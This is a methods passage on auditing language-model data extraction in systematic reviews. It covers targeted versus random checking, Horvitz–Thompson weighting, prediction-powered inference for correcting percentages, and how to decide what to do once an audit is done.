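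Cochrane tells people who check reviews to look for numbers that stand out, such as a single outlying result, perfect agreement between trials, or a trial that is more precise than its size would suggest. These are sensible places to start, and the last would catch many standard errors entered as standard deviations. But a team that checks only surprising values will bias its results towards what it expected.

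Suppose a review has 20 trials of equal weight, each with a true effect of 0.20. The model wrongly records the effect as 0.60 for two trials and −0.20 for two others. These errors cancel out, so the average is still 0.20. The reviewers expect the treatment to work, so they find the two negative results odd and correct them. They don't check the two results of 0.60, which seem encouraging but believable. The average is now (18 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.60) / 20 = 0.24, so the pooled estimate is less accurate than before, even though both corrections were right.

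Scoring values by their influence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if surprising values also score higher. Statistical agencies, which call this kind of targeting selective editing, face the same difficulty with survey data. Ilves and Laitila propose that, after checking the high-scoring records, staff also check a probability sample of the rest, in which every record has a known chance of selection. The agency uses the errors in that sample to estimate the bias from the unchecked records, then subtracts it. *Estimation with probability edited survey data under nonresponse* (Ilves, 2025) extends the method to surveys in which some people never reply, a gap similar to the one reviewers face when they can't obtain a paper.

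The review team should also check a random sample of everything the targeted check leaves out. The team should choose which cells to check before seeing which way the results point, and check a welcome result as closely as an unwelcome one.

### Weighting the checks

The results of a targeted check need weighting, like the separate samples of filled and empty cells in the previous section. In general, an error in a cell that had a probability *π* of selection counts 1/*π* times:

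$$\text{estimated number of wrong cells} = \sum_{\text{checked cells}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *e* is 1 for a wrong cell and 0 for a correct one. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Applied to a review with 3,000 values, it might look like this:

| Group of values | Values | Checked | Wrong | Each error counts as | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a main pooled estimate | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
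| Highest-ranked of the rest | 200 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 2,400 | 120 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 3,000 | 720 | 33 | | 90 |

The estimated error rate is 90 / 3,000 = 3.0%, compared with 33 / 720 = 4.6% without the weights. Correcting the 33 errors leaves about 57 wrong values, all of them in the last group if the checker missed nothing. At a minute per value, checking 720 values takes 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 3,000.

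Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last group. Finding 3 errors in 120 values gives an exact interval of 0.5% to 7.1%, or between 12 and 171 wrong values among the 2,400. The error rate for the whole table could then be from 1.4% to 6.7%, and the range would be wider if errors cluster within papers. This uncertainty may be acceptable, because a team that has checked all the values behind its main results needs less precision about the rest. But if the team had checked none of the 2,400, it would have no estimate of their error rate.

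### A proposal for clinical guidelines

*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) applies targeted checking to Quicker, a system of language models that drafts a recommendation for doctors in 20 to 40 minutes. Quicker's developers reported a precision of only about 72% for the numbers it extracts, and its ratings of trials' risk of bias agreed poorly with those of guideline panels.

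Zhang and Fu argue that rechecking everything would cancel out the time saved. They propose a short checklist aimed at the weakest steps:

- Confirm that a sample of borderline studies belongs in the review.
- Verify the primary outcomes and key effect estimates of high-impact trials.
- Review the risk-of-bias ratings, especially for selective reporting and missing data.
- Confirm that each recommendation fits the evidence attached to it.

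The checklist rightly covers more than extracted numbers, since wrongly excluding a trial can distort a recommendation as much as a wrong mean. But Zhang and Fu don't define a high-impact trial, and in the five-trial example, defining it by weight would have steered the checker away from the error. The checklist also leaves out a random sample of the remaining numbers. If the 72% applied to those too, more than a quarter would be wrong, and the panel would have no way to find out.

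Nobody has tested the checklist. Zhang and Fu had no access to Quicker and present their safeguards as hypotheses for others to study.

### Correcting a percentage without rechecking every paper

For some results, checking a random sample can correct the answer as well as estimate the error rate, even though most of the table stays unchecked. Suppose a model has labelled 40% of 1,000 papers as randomised trials. A person checks 100 of the papers, chosen at random, and finds that the model wrongly labelled 8 as randomised and missed 3 that are. The model overcounted by a net 5 papers in 100, so the corrected share is 40% − 5% = 35%.

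Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. Let *f* be the model's label for a paper, 1 for randomised and 0 for not, and *Y* the label after the audit. With *N* papers that only the model has labelled and *n* audited papers,

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(f)}{N}}$$

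The second sum is the model's average error. In the example, the model is wrong on 11% of papers and its average error is 0.05, so the variance of its errors is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The variance of the labels is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.1075/100 + 0.24/1,000) = 3.6 percentage points. Using only the 100 audited papers, of which 35 are randomised, the standard error would be √(0.35 × 0.65/100) = 4.8 points. Without the model's labels, a person would have to audit about 173 papers to reach a standard error of 3.6 points.

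These figures apply when the 1,000 papers are a sample from a larger literature. If the review is only about those 1,000, the 40% is exact, and the standard errors fall to about 3.1 and 4.5 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew the formula for an average as the difference estimator. It works like the correction Ilves and Laitila propose. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

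Poor labels can make the corrected estimate less precise than the audit alone. If the model were wrong on 30 of the 100 papers, 15 in each direction, the standard error would be 5.7 points, compared with 4.9 for the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. With good labels, the adjustment also lowers the standard error in the first example from 3.6 points to about 3.2.

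The method can also be used to plan the size of an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, given how many machine labels it has. In the example, reaching a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 279 audited papers with the original formula, compared with 364 without the model's labels. Treating the model's labels as correct would make the necessary audit look smaller than it is.

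The correction is valid however inaccurate the model is, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that it requires predictions made independently of the audited data. Here too, a revised prompt requires a fresh sample. The correction also depends on the auditor reading the papers correctly.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a summary without correcting the individual entries behind it. The team learns that about 35% of the papers are randomised trials, but not which of the other 900 labels are wrong. It suits descriptive results, such as the share of studies that used a certain method or the average study size. It is little use for a pooled estimate from five trials, because the reviewers need the right numbers from each trial and can check them all in an afternoon.

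### What to do after an audit

After the audit, the team can correct the wrong cells and stop, extend the check, or extract a whole field again. One overall error rate is a poor basis for that decision, because accuracy usually differs between fields. For example, in *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, published in November 2026, two people audited 25 of the 220 included reviews and found 998 of 1,075 fields correct.

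| Field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 96.7% |
| Effect estimate | 94.6% |
| Confidence interval | 91.3% |
| Number of studies | 90.2% |
| All fields | 92.8% |

If the other 195 reviews have the same error rate, about 600 of their fields are wrong. The published interval for overall accuracy, 91.1% to 94.2%, matches what 1,075 independent fields would give, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. If the reviewers use confidence intervals to compare treatments, an error in an interval matters more than an error in the number of studies.

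The kind of error should guide the decision as much as the number. Suppose a team with 200 papers checks 50 values in each of four columns:

| Column | Wrong | What the errors have in common | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 of 50 | Nothing | Correct the cell |
| Number randomised | 3 of 50 | All from trials with three groups | Check every trial with three or more groups |
| Length of follow-up | 4 of 50 | Nothing | Check more papers |
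| Standard deviation | 9 of 50 | Standard errors in the wrong column | Extract the column again |

If a check finds an error in the country column, correcting that cell is enough, because the column only describes the trials and a few more errors would do little harm. The team should check every value in a column used to calculate the main estimate, whether or not an error has been found there.

It makes sense to check more values when the team can't yet tell how high a column's error rate is, or when the errors suggest a problem with a particular group of papers. For length of follow-up, the exact interval for the error rate runs from 2% to 19%. A rate of 2% might be tolerable but 19% wouldn't be, so the team needs to check more values before it decides. Finding several kinds of error is another reason to check more. In Xu and colleagues' data, correcting the errors changed the effect by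 at least 20% in 11 of 39 meta-analyses with two or more kinds of error (28%), compared with 26 of 249 with only one kind (10%).

Extracting a field again is worthwhile when many errors have one cause that the team can remove. For the standard deviations, the team could add a column to the form for the type of number reported, so that software can convert the values. If the model failed because the table was an image or the definition needed expert judgement, a person may have to extract the data instead. Either way, the team has to check a new random sample of the field's values and recalculate every result that uses them.

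Zhang and Fu recommend setting such limits before the work starts and having the system stop when its output falls below them. Deciding in advance is especially important for the main outcome. Otherwise, a team may correct only a few cells if it likes its pooled estimate and extract the whole column again if it doesn't.
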